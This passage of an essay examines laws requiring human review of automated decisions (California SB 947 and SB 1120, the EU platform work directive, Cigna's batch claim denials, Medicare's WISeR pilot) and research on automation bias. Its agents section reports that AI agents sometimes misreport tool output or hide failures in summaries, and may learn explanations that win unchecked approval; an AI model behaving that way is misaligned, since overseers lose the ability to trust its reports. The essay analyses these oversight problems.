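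By then the bill had lost a clause that let workers sue for damages, as the versions in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show. The last amendments, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August, replaced "worker" with "employee" and removed deactivation from the main provisions. They also replaced the right to a copy of twelve months of one's data with the right to a description of that data. The final text requires corroboration instead of the investigation required in the June version.

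The change from "worker" to "employee" excludes gig workers. The statute has no separate clause exempting them, although a critical article in the National Law Review (2026) describes a specific carveout. Because the statute protects only employees, a driver whom an app treats as an independent contractor would first have to establish that she is an employee. Uber and Lyft registered their opposition to the June version, as did dozens of trade associations and local governments. Most drivers in California will have no right to a human decision under SB 947, whereas in the EU drivers were the first group to receive a specific right to one.

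### One dismissal under three laws

Suppose a grocery app employs a courier and uses software to score her on deliveries per hour. Over three weeks, the tills at one shop keep failing and she spends nine hours waiting outside, which the software records as idle time. Her score falls to 61, below the cut-off of 70, and the software recommends dismissal. A manager receives 40 such recommendations every Monday and approves them all in ten minutes, an average of 15 seconds each.

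Suppose first that she works in Estonia and Estonian law follows the wording of the directive. The platform should have told her on her first day which factors the software considers and how much each counts. On the day of her dismissal, she receives written reasons that mention idle time. She asks for a review and explains about the tills, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If she goes to court, the judge can order the platform to disclose evidence, including confidential evidence, so she may obtain the log that shows 40 approvals in ten minutes. The directive does not define what it means for a human to "take" a decision, but a judge who followed the Amsterdam reasoning would probably conclude that the manager had not taken this one.

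In Milan, the courier has rights under the directive, which Italy has also put into national law, and under Article 41. Article 41 would also protect a warehouse worker with the same score, even though a warehouse is not normally a digital labour platform. On request, the employer must explain the reasons for the decision, the main factors and how far the AI contributed to it. If the employer answered that the AI recommended dismissal and the manager agreed, that would be close to an admission, because the decision had to be independent. A better-advised employer would reply that the manager considered the score among other things. The courier would then need evidence of how the manager worked, and the decree is too new for courts to have settled who must prove that the decision was independent.

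If the courier works in Los Angeles, the manager's Monday routine would probably break the law. Crowell & Moring warn employers that rubber-stamping will not satisfy the statute. A slightly more careful routine might satisfy it, such as opening the courier's location records, seeing nine hours without movement and concluding that the score is correct. The statute does not require anyone to ask the courier why she was standing still. If the manager did ask, and found the score misleading, the employer could not use it.

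A worker dismissed in California because of an algorithm's score may first have trouble finding out that the score existed. If her employer sends her notice of it, she has the proof that shifts the burden to the employer. Otherwise, she needs a colleague who knows about the software or an investigation by the Labor Commissioner, who enforces state employment law. Employment in California is generally at will, so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. Her employer could therefore tell her that it no longer needs her, without mentioning the score.

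### What a breach costs

In Italy, a dismissal that breaks the rule on human involvement is void, so the contract legally continues. Under Italian dismissal law, the worker can generally return to her job and claim pay for the period in between, though courts have yet to apply this to Article 41. The employer may then examine the case properly and dismiss her again if it has valid grounds, but it will still have paid her wages for the months the first dispute lasted. Because every unexamined dismissal carries the same risk, real review is a sensible precaution even for an employer with no interest in fairness. The sanction can also produce odd results, since a worker who performed badly could get her job back because her manager was careless.

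An employer that breaches California's law faces a civil penalty of $500, or 25 hours' pay at $20 an hour, and the statute does not void the dismissal. A dismissed worker cannot sue under the law for damages such as lost wages or compensation for distress. The Labor Commissioner may investigate and order temporary relief, and public prosecutors may go to court, but neither is obliged to take up her case. She may be able to sue for civil penalties on the state's behalf under California's Private Attorneys General Act, but these would not replace her income.

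An employer could owe more than the $500, because the statute also allows punitive damages and lawyers' fees, in a clause that oddly lists punitive damages as a kind of injunctive relief. One careless process could produce hundreds of violations. But these penalties deter an employer only if it expects someone to detect and pursue violations, and most individual employees have neither the information nor much financial reason to do so. A federal bill, the No Robot Bosses Act, would let workers sue for actual losses or for up to $20,000 per violation, and $40,000 if the violation was wilful or repeated. The National Law Review's critic thinks the bill is unlikely to advance.

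Under the directive, the courier is entitled to have an unlawful decision corrected or, if that is impossible, to adequate compensation. Whether her dismissal stands depends on national law. Data protection authorities enforce the rules on algorithmic management where they concern personal data, and can impose fines as large as those for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR. Unions and other organisations with a legitimate interest can bring cases for workers, which helps people whose individual losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

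Of the three, nullity helps an individual worker most, because she can obtain it without persuading an official to act. The directive's fines are a greater threat to a company that breaks the rules systematically. California's penalty is too small to deter a large employer unless prosecutors bring many cases or courts award large punitive damages.

### Late transposition

A directive is an instruction to governments, so a courier generally cannot enforce it against a private platform until their member state has written it into national law. By late November 2026, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had done so, according to Human Rights Watch. Eight states, including Germany, had not published a draft, and France's labour minister had acknowledged that France would miss the deadline.

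The Hungarian news site 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) relays a slightly later count by EUobserver, which adds Lithuania to the three states that met the deadline. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws that gave platform workers employee status.

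The European Commission can take late states to the Court of Justice, which can impose fines. In 2025 the Court fined Germany €34 million for its delay in transposing a directive on whistle-blowers. Such cases take years, however, and Human Rights Watch suspects that some governments are waiting in the hope that the EU will weaken the platform work directive first. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone, a researcher at the European Trade Union Institute, attributes the delays to elections, which several of the late countries have just held or are about to hold. She worries more that the Czech government could use transposition to reduce protections in other sectors. The directive forbids states from using it to justify lowering existing protection for platform workers, but that clause does not mention other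 workers.

Member states can also add to the directive when they transpose it, as Poland's draft law would. According to Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026), the draft would let the labour inspectorate reclassify a freelancer as an employee and would apply the presumption of employment to intermediaries as well as platforms. If it passes, a courier who works for a subcontractor in Warsaw could gain employee status more easily than the directive requires.

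### Employers' objections and the unions' case

The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations argued that the June version of SB 947 covered low-risk software and businesses of every size, so any misstep could lead to costly litigation for a small employer. They agreed that dismissing people solely on the basis of automated tools was a legitimate concern, but thought the bill was poorly tailored to it. They also feared it would discourage the use of tools that could reduce bias in human decisions. The later version allows no damages suits and imposes no duty to investigate independently, so much of the argument about litigation and compliance costs no longer applies, although the vague threshold will still create legal work. The objection about bias holds up better, because a manager who overrules an accurate score may do so out of dislike for the employee, and the law requires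 no one to corroborate decisions made without software.

In Europe, employers' main concern is the presumption of employment. *EU Platform Work Directive*, by Littler, a law firm that represents employers, expects the presumption to be particularly problematic and warns of a wave of claims from people who say platforms have misclassified them. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. Few are likely to object much to having a manager sign dismissals, which costs a platform far less than holiday pay and social security contributions for its whole workforce.

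The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, and its allies replied that the law let employers keep their software and required only that a person check its most serious consequences. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial CV-writing site, in which 60% of managers used AI for critical decisions about staff. A fifth of those managers, or about 12% of those surveyed, let it make final decisions alone. The source calls for some caution, but even a much lower rate would mean many dismissals that no person had considered.

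The unions' case is strongest on errors that workers cannot correct themselves. The committee's analysis describes a company's delivery drivers, who lost bonuses because AI cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut in front of them. SB 947 would probably not have helped, because losing a bonus is not dismissal and not necessarily discipline. Under the directive, drivers for a platform could at least demand an explanation and a review. Tea Jarc of the European Trade Union Confederation argues more broadly that AI is subjecting more and more workers to intrusive algorithmic management and that governments' delays are denying millions of people basic rights.

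### Dismissals that involve no score

These laws govern who decides to dismiss a worker and on what evidence, but they don't restrict an employer's freedom to automate the job. If the grocery app replaces all its couriers with delivery robots, it doesn't need productivity scores to choose whom to dismiss. A manager can consider the plan for months, decide independently and sign each letter by hand. The directive does require platforms to inform and consult workers' representatives before they introduce or substantially change automated systems that monitor workers or make decisions about them, and larger platforms must pay for an expert to advise the representatives. This duty doesn't cover delivery robots, which do neither, and it doesn't let the representatives veto a change.

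Human review requirements create few jobs for reviewers. A platform that considers 40 dismissals a week and spends an hour on each needs one full-time reviewer, even if it has thousands of couriers. California's legislature dealt with notice of AI-driven layoffs in a separate bill, SB 951, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection examined.

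## Doctors' sign-off on insurers' automated denials

American health insurers needed human approval for some automated decisions well before California legislated on dismissals. In many states, a doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, appear to have refused hundreds of thousands of claims in little more than a second each. Yet this ought to be one of the stronger review requirements, because the reviewer is highly trained and the patient often has both a contract and a statute to rely on.

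### Why a doctor has to refuse

An insurer's software can reject a claim for administrative reasons, such as an expired policy or a missing billing code, without any medical knowledge. A refusal on medical grounds means the insurer considers the treatment not "medically necessary". It may decide this before the treatment, which is called prior authorisation, or after the bill arrives. Medical necessity depends on the patient, since a blood test that is essential for one person may be pointless for another.

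ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, described the usual procedure in 2023. Staff enter the claim into the insurer's system, a nurse screens it, and a doctor employed by the insurer, called a medical director, decides. Regulators expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and use her own expertise. Former executives said a refusal could cost up to a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often found it cheaper to pay for a low-priced test than to question it.

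When patients sued Cigna in July 2023, California already had a rule that only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, could refuse a request as medically unnecessary (quoted in U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Under this rule, an insurer could let software approve claims, sort them or prepare refusals, as long as a qualified person made the decision to refuse.

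### Cigna's list of approved tests

Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna recruited in 2010, worked with his team on a cheaper way to refuse small claims. They listed tests and procedures alongside the diagnoses that justified each one, and Cigna called the list PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). If the diagnosis on a claim did not match the list, the software marked the claim for refusal, and a medical director signed the refusals in batches. Former employees told ProPublica and The Capitol Forum that the doctors saw no patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

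According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors signed off on automated denials of more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, received one such refusal for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. More review time alone might not have helped him, since the second doctor apparently considered his records and still reached the wrong answer.

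Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and that, because the reviews took place after treatment, nobody lost care. Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* quotes the company's statement that only "a small subset of services" goes through PxDx.

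In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure. It says its medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. But the software had already compared the procedure with the diagnosis, so a doctor who spent a full minute on the same few items would mostly have repeated the software's work.

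### From 100 hours to 50,000

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If a doctor instead needs ten minutes to open each file, read the patient's history and compare it with the policy, the same refusals take 50,000 hours. A doctor who works 2,000 hours a year works about 333 hours in two months, so the first total is less than a third of one doctor's time over that period, and the second would occupy 150 doctors.

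A rule that only a doctor may refuse a claim determines who signs the refusal, but not how much human work must go into it. Until a court or regulator decides what counts as a review, that amount can vary by a factor of 500.

Muney told ProPublica that manual review would mean hiring many more medical directors, which he considered inefficient. But an insurer could also respond by refusing fewer claims. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding a certain nerve test to the list would lead to 17,800 refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. If each conventional refusal cost $200, refusing all those claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, so Cigna would have done better to keep paying for the test. A ten-minute check by a doctor who costs $150 an hour would cost $25, so the refusals would still have been profitable. A moderate review requirement would therefore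 have created work for doctors, but a demanding one might have protected these patients without creating any, because Cigna would have had reason to pay the claims.

### What California added

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 1120 in September 2024, and it took effect on 1 January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The office of Senator Becker, who wrote the bill, calls it the Physicians Make Decisions Act and presents it as a way to ensure good treatment, not to protect doctors' jobs.

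*California SB 1120* (AGORA, 2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision and must consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, medical history. The older rule specified who could deny care, while SB 1120 also specifies what that person must consider. A medical director who sees only a procedure code, a diagnosis code and a policy would struggle to comply. In its answer to the patients' lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but that argument would not help under SB 1120, which also covers any "other software tool".

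The statute requires a health plan to explain each denial in writing, with the criteria and clinical reasons. When the plan writes to the patient's doctor, it must name the professional responsible for the denial and give that person's direct telephone number. It must also file its review procedures with the state regulator, including how it uses and oversees the software.

The provisions on health plans set no minimum review time and no maximum caseload, and they do not require a record of how long the reviewer spent on a case or how many refusals she signed that day. Their only time limits are deadlines for the plan: five business days for an ordinary request, 72 hours for an urgent one, and 30 days for a review after treatment. A plan with too few doctors can meet these deadlines by having them review faster.

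The regulator must check compliance during its periodic on-site surveys and discuss it in the resulting report. It can also inspect the software and penalize each failure, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime (California Legislature, 2025). Unlike the dismissed employee under SB 947, a patient does not need to discover the software's role before the state can act.

The blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* (Kuzma, 2026) lists Washington, Texas and Arizona as other states where AI alone may not refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. If a law forbids only refusals by AI "alone", an insurer could argue, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that any human participation is enough.

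### The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth

The case against Cigna concerns California's earlier physician rule and the terms of the patients' insurance plans, which required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had met this requirement because its doctors operated the system. In March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument, holding that the plans did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm.

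At that stage the judge had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. But the judge treated review time as evidence of whether a doctor decided at all, even though neither the statute nor the plans specified how long a review must take.

The case has since become much smaller. The court dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the six original plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. A fourth left in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Of the two who remain, one brought his state-law claim too late, so only Samantha Dababneh can still rely on California's physician rule.

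By 24 August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed that the patients apply on 29 October to represent a wider class, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

UnitedHealth faces a similar case over nH Predict, a program its subsidiary naviHealth uses in connection with care in skilled nursing facilities. Patients with Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, allege that the program replaced doctors' decisions. Federal law displaced several of their state-law claims. The surviving claims rest on plan documents that promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians".

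The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works (though not its source code), what incentives staff had and how an internal board oversaw the program. The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase does not by itself show that the additional refusals were wrong. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) records that the parties were still arguing in August 2026 over whether the company could add a defence a year after the deadline.

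These claims depend largely on the insurers' own promises, so an insurer could reduce its legal risk by promising less in future plans. It cannot change a statute, but the Minnesota case shows that federal law may prevent Medicare patients from relying on state rules.

### Medicare's pilot with paid reviewers

Traditional Medicare rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026, when the federal government began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. Six companies use AI to help review requests for more than a dozen kinds of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington.

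The government had reason to look for waste. Average spending per service on skin substitutes, one of the treatments covered by Medicare's AI review pilot, rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to figures from KFF, a health policy research organisation, cited in Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Under the pilot's rules, only licensed clinicians may recommend that Medicare refuse payment.

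The companies' pay gives them a reason to deny claims. They receive a percentage of the resulting savings, though the government can penalise them for inappropriate decisions or frequent appeals, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews* (2026). EFF, a digital rights group that sued to obtain the pilot's records, found that a low quality score reduces a company's payment by only 5–10%. If payment rises in proportion to savings, a company that increases its savings by 12% through careless denials still earns slightly more after a 10% cut, unless enough patients win on appeal.

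The same records show that two of the companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, refused more requests than it approved, and the government demanded a plan to correct its performance.

HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study that compared the six states with the rest of the country. In the pilot's first six months, epidural steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other covered treatments fell by 19.5%, relative to their earlier levels. Hannah Neprash, one of the two researchers, said they could not yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Critics in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* doubt that a clinician's approval is a sufficient safeguard, because busy clinicians often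 defer to the software.

### Measuring the review

It is unclear whether any regulator has measured how long doctors spend on a denial since these laws took effect. California's regulator must report on compliance, but SB 1120 does not require the report to include review times or reversal rates.

A federal rule now makes many insurers publish figures on prior authorisation. The first data, for 2025, show refusal rates of 12% in Medicare Advantage, 14% in privately managed Medicaid plans and 18% among insurers on the public marketplaces, according to *Where prior authorization stands*, by Becker's. These rates do not measure how carefully anyone read the requests. In a June letter published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked for WISeR's appeal rates and the time between a request and its decision. But that time includes any wait in a queue, so it does not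 show how long a reviewer spent on the request.

Reversal rates are more informative, though they cover only the people who appeal. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, by Becker's, repeats a federal inspector general's 2018 finding that 75% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage were overturned. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the rate among everyone else could be lower. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, nobody would re-examine 285,000 of 300,000 refusals. A regulator could avoid this problem by having independent doctors reassess a random sample of all refusals.

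Caseloads are easier to check. Cigna already sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases each handled. The doctor who refused 121,000 claims in two months could have spent at most about ten seconds on each, on average, even if she had worked full time and done nothing else. A regulator can work this out from the number of refusals and the doctor's working hours, without opening a patient's file. It could set a maximum caseload, or require the insurer to justify caseloads above a certain level.

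A fixed minimum time per file would be cruder than a caseload limit, since some refusals are simple and a doctor could leave a file open while doing something else. A caseload limit is harder to evade because an insurer that wants to refuse more claims must employ more doctors. It would still need the random sample alongside it, since a doctor with ten minutes per file can still accept the software's decision without checking it. Either standard would raise insurers' costs, which they could pass on in premiums.

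## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch machine errors

Even if a caseload limit gave an insurer's doctor ten minutes to review each denial, she could still miss the incorrect denials. Laws on credit, dismissal and insurance all depend on a qualified reviewer noticing the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested whether judges, police officers, students and paid volunteers notice such mistakes, and most of the results are discouraging.

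### What oversight policies take for granted

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight. Twenty-three are laws or bills and eight are official guidance. The other ten concern American risk scores, some for criminal defendants and one that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does, and fourteen stress that officials may depart from the algorithm. Only seven ask for "meaningful" human input, and none of those seven defines the term precisely.

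Green concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The seven stricter documents suggest that a reviewer must be able to overrule the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the relevant information. Judges in several American jurisdictions could overrule risk scores, and often did so to detain defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In the studies Green cites, explanations of an algorithm's output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust a wrong answer more. Police officers in London who checked live facial recognition matches judged them correct three times as often as they were.

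A judge who detains more people than a risk score recommends is not necessarily making a mistake, because the score predicts one thing, such as a new arrest, and she has to weigh others. Treating people with the same score differently by race is harder to explain innocently. As a counterexample, an evaluation in Allegheny County found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

Green's other main conclusion is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, because the judges kept discretion over the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score has no use if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and still raises the concerns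 that troubled the court if it does.

Officials can also blame the reviewer afterwards. When Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. These cases show how a human reviewer can shield the people who chose the system from blame. We cannot tell from them how often agencies would have rejected a system if no oversight policy had reassured them.

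Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator with such a list in mind sees that software is consistent but inflexible and adds a person to supply the flexibility, but the combination may have the weaknesses of both. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators took steps that uncovered the reactor core. One instrument showed an open valve as closed, and none showed whether water covered the core, so a more careful operator could have made the same mistake.

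### What happens when people can correct the machine

In autumn 2021 Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH Zurich to predict other people's maths test results from short personal profiles, an experiment they summarise in *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs). The students could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers matched the two sources so that their advice was almost identical, and told the students that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average.

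When students could not adjust the algorithm's advice, they chose to use it 66% of the time. When they could adjust it, that share rose by seven percentage points, and they felt more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the estimates less accurate. They were less likely to correct large errors than small ones, and when they did correct large errors, they tended to make smaller adjustments.

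For predictions that started from the algorithm's advice, the loss of accuracy could have been due to chance. The failure on large errors is more worrying, because reviewers are there to stop those errors. An experienced loan officer with a full file might do better than a student with a short profile. Still, the chance to intervene made people more willing to use the algorithm but did not improve its results. Green fears that oversight policies have the same effect on governments.

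*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis in which Vaccaro and co-authors pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, combinations of people and AI systems did significantly worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to reduce accuracy in decisions but improve content creation. The combination typically did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people, but it beat both when people outperformed the AI. Taken alone, the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect.

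This is a demanding comparison because a loan officer who uses software may decide better than she would without it and still decide worse than the software alone. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't imply that lenders should take the software away from their officers. But the comparison is the right one for a review requirement, because without the requirement the lender would let the software decide.

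### How a good reviewer can add errors

Suppose the lender's software refuses 1,000 applicants and is wrong about 10 of them. An officer reviews all the refusals and corrects 8 of the 10 mistakes, a far better rate than most people achieved in these experiments. But she also overturns 2% of the 990 correct refusals, or about 20, so the lender ends up with about 22 wrong decisions instead of 10.

Let *p* be the share of the software's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct decisions that she overturns. Her review removes *cp* errors per decision and adds *f*(1 − *p*), so it improves accuracy only if *cp* > *f*(1 − *p*). With an error rate of 1%, the officer who catches 80% of errors must overturn less than about 0.8% of the correct refusals to improve accuracy. She overturns 2%, so her review lowers it. If the software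 were wrong in 250 cases out of 1,000, the same officer would correct 200 errors and overturn 15 correct decisions, so her review would improve accuracy.

This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a legislature need not. If a wrongful refusal does three times as much harm as a bad loan, correcting 8 wrongful refusals prevents more harm than 20 bad loans cause. A law could also let the reviewer overturn a refusal only when she finds specific evidence against it, which would reduce *f*, but probably *c* as well.

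Recchia and colleagues tested a method that ought to raise *c*. They recruited 192 people online to answer difficult two-choice questions, 75% of which GPT-4, a model from 2023, answered correctly. They told participants that the model was usually but not always correct. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both answers, and then everyone could question it freely. Reading both sides made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong but gave no overall advantage, probably because it also led some people away from correct answers.

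In another experiment, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and one group also received research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. Searching for evidence was evidently not enough to prevent this. People tend to notice evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias.

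An earlier study had more encouraging results. In 2022, Bowman and co-authors found that people who talked to a language model answered more questions correctly than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that successful participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works when people know things the model does not, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

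### Automation bias, rare errors and lost skill

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. An omission error occurs when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer misses a forged payslip that the software did not flag. A commission error occurs when a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an officer confirms a refusal for low income even though the payslip shows a high income. According to Green, experts make these mistakes too, and training reduces the bias but does not eliminate it.

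Software can also influence people who don't always follow it. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores led judges, law students and laypeople to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A loan officer who sees a default probability of 14% at the top of the file may likewise think less about why the applicant missed a payment, even if she sometimes departs from the score.

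Attention also declines when errors are rare. If the software makes one mistake in every 1,000 refusals and an officer reads 50 refusals a day, she encounters a mistake about once every 20 working days. People who seldom need to intervene gradually lose track of what the system is doing, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes as a well-established problem in automation research.

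In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students. Each tutor reviewed at least five anonymised conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour. The tutors disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments made any difference. A filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the task more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases gave them a sense of community. But they continued to doubt that the work mattered, which the researchers attribute to the oversight process rather than the interface. The lecturer used their feedback to update the assistant only once. The study did not aim to measure how many errors the tutors caught, and eight people are too few for statistical tests, but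 it gives a plausible reason why reviewers stop trying.

Loss of skill happens more slowly. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more of a task, but must still take over in the hardest cases. Crootof and colleagues call the result "skill fade". An officer who has confirmed scores for five years may no longer be able to assess a freelancer's accounts on her own. In a recent, preliminary study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions, but this does not show that they became worse at judging essays.

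*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that people who learn a task with AI may not develop the knowledge they need to supervise the AI. If firms also hire fewer young workers in occupations exposed to AI, as the Stanford payroll data suggest, they may eventually run short of people who can do the reviews the law requires.

### Why long tasks make review harder

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps with little human direction. A lender's agent might request an applicant's bank statements, look up her employer, write to her, recalculate her income and then refuse the loan. If the agent asks for approval at each of 12 steps, an officer who handles 30 applications a day receives 360 requests. Users in this position often keep approving requests but stop paying close attention to them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026,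 calls this "approval fatigue".

A mistake at an early step can also carry through to the final decision. If the agent confuses two employers with similar names, every later calculation may be done correctly but use the wrong salary. An officer who checks only the final refusal will find it consistent with the file. Agents also sometimes misreport what a tool returned, or write a summary that conceals a failure. To detect this, the officer would have to compare the summary with the log of what the agent did, which may be long and technical.

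Automation bias becomes more likely because the officer has less time to form her own view at each step. She pays less attention because most requests are harmless, and her skills fade faster because the agent does the surrounding work as well as the final assessment. Experienced software developers already take shortcuts when they oversee coding agents. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes the automated tests.

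Developers may then worsen the problem by training the agent on users' approvals. A tired officer is more likely to approve a short, confident explanation. If developers treat her approval as evidence of good work, they may teach the agent to write explanations that people accept without checking. The paper presents this as a risk but does not measure it in a working system.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. According to the paper, the two cases differ because a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions, often several steps into a plan. This difference is real, but it does not show that people will fail to adapt. Most of the paper's evidence comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots and from developers' own accounts, so it supports the direction of the claimed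 effect better than its size.

### Conditions under which review works

A reviewer who lacks the authority to change the outcome will not prevent many errors, but having that authority does little on its own. The judges in Green's survey had full authority to depart from risk scores but no reliable way to tell when they should.

Having a real choice affects how responsible reviewers feel. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people monitor a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen always showed six possible actions, but a support system let participants select six, four, two or one of them, depending on their group. In the last round, every action led to a crash. Participants with one selectable action could reject it, but did so in only about 3% of decisions. They felt less responsible than participants in the other three groups, who felt about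 equally responsible.

The participants with only one option also made the most accurate decisions, because up to the last round the system always left the right action available. When a machine is that reliable, removing the human's choice improves the result, but the person can hardly be held responsible for it. A lender that gave its loan officers only a "confirm" button would be in the same position if its software were nearly perfect, and in a much worse one otherwise.

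Reviewers need time just as much. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework by researchers in psychology, law and computer science, lists it among the organisational conditions for effective oversight. Nobody can read a medical file in the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on each denial. But the participants who searched online had a chance to investigate and still grew more confident in wrong answers. A rule on minimum time or maximum caseload therefore lets reviewers examine a case properly, but does not ensure that they judge it correctly.

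The evidence is better for giving reviewers information that the machine doesn't have. In the meta-analysis, people and AI working together beat either one alone when the person was the better of the two, and Bowman's participants seem to have done well because they knew things the model did not. Allegheny County's staff may have caught so many errors because they could consider the details of the call as well as the score. At the lender, an officer who telephones the applicant has a better chance of finding a mistake than one who rereads the data the software used.

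A reviewer's judgment can also be more independent if she decides before she sees the machine's answer. Green cites two studies in which prompting people to decide first improved how they worked with algorithms. Such prompts prevent "anchoring", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The drawback is that the software saves the lender hardly any time if an officer decides every case from scratch. Reviewing every case this way would, however, keep many officers employed, which few other designs for human review do. If the lender did this for a random 5% of files, it would still learn how often the software was wrong but would need only a small team. There is also some evidence that users dislike systems that stop them relying too heavily on AI.

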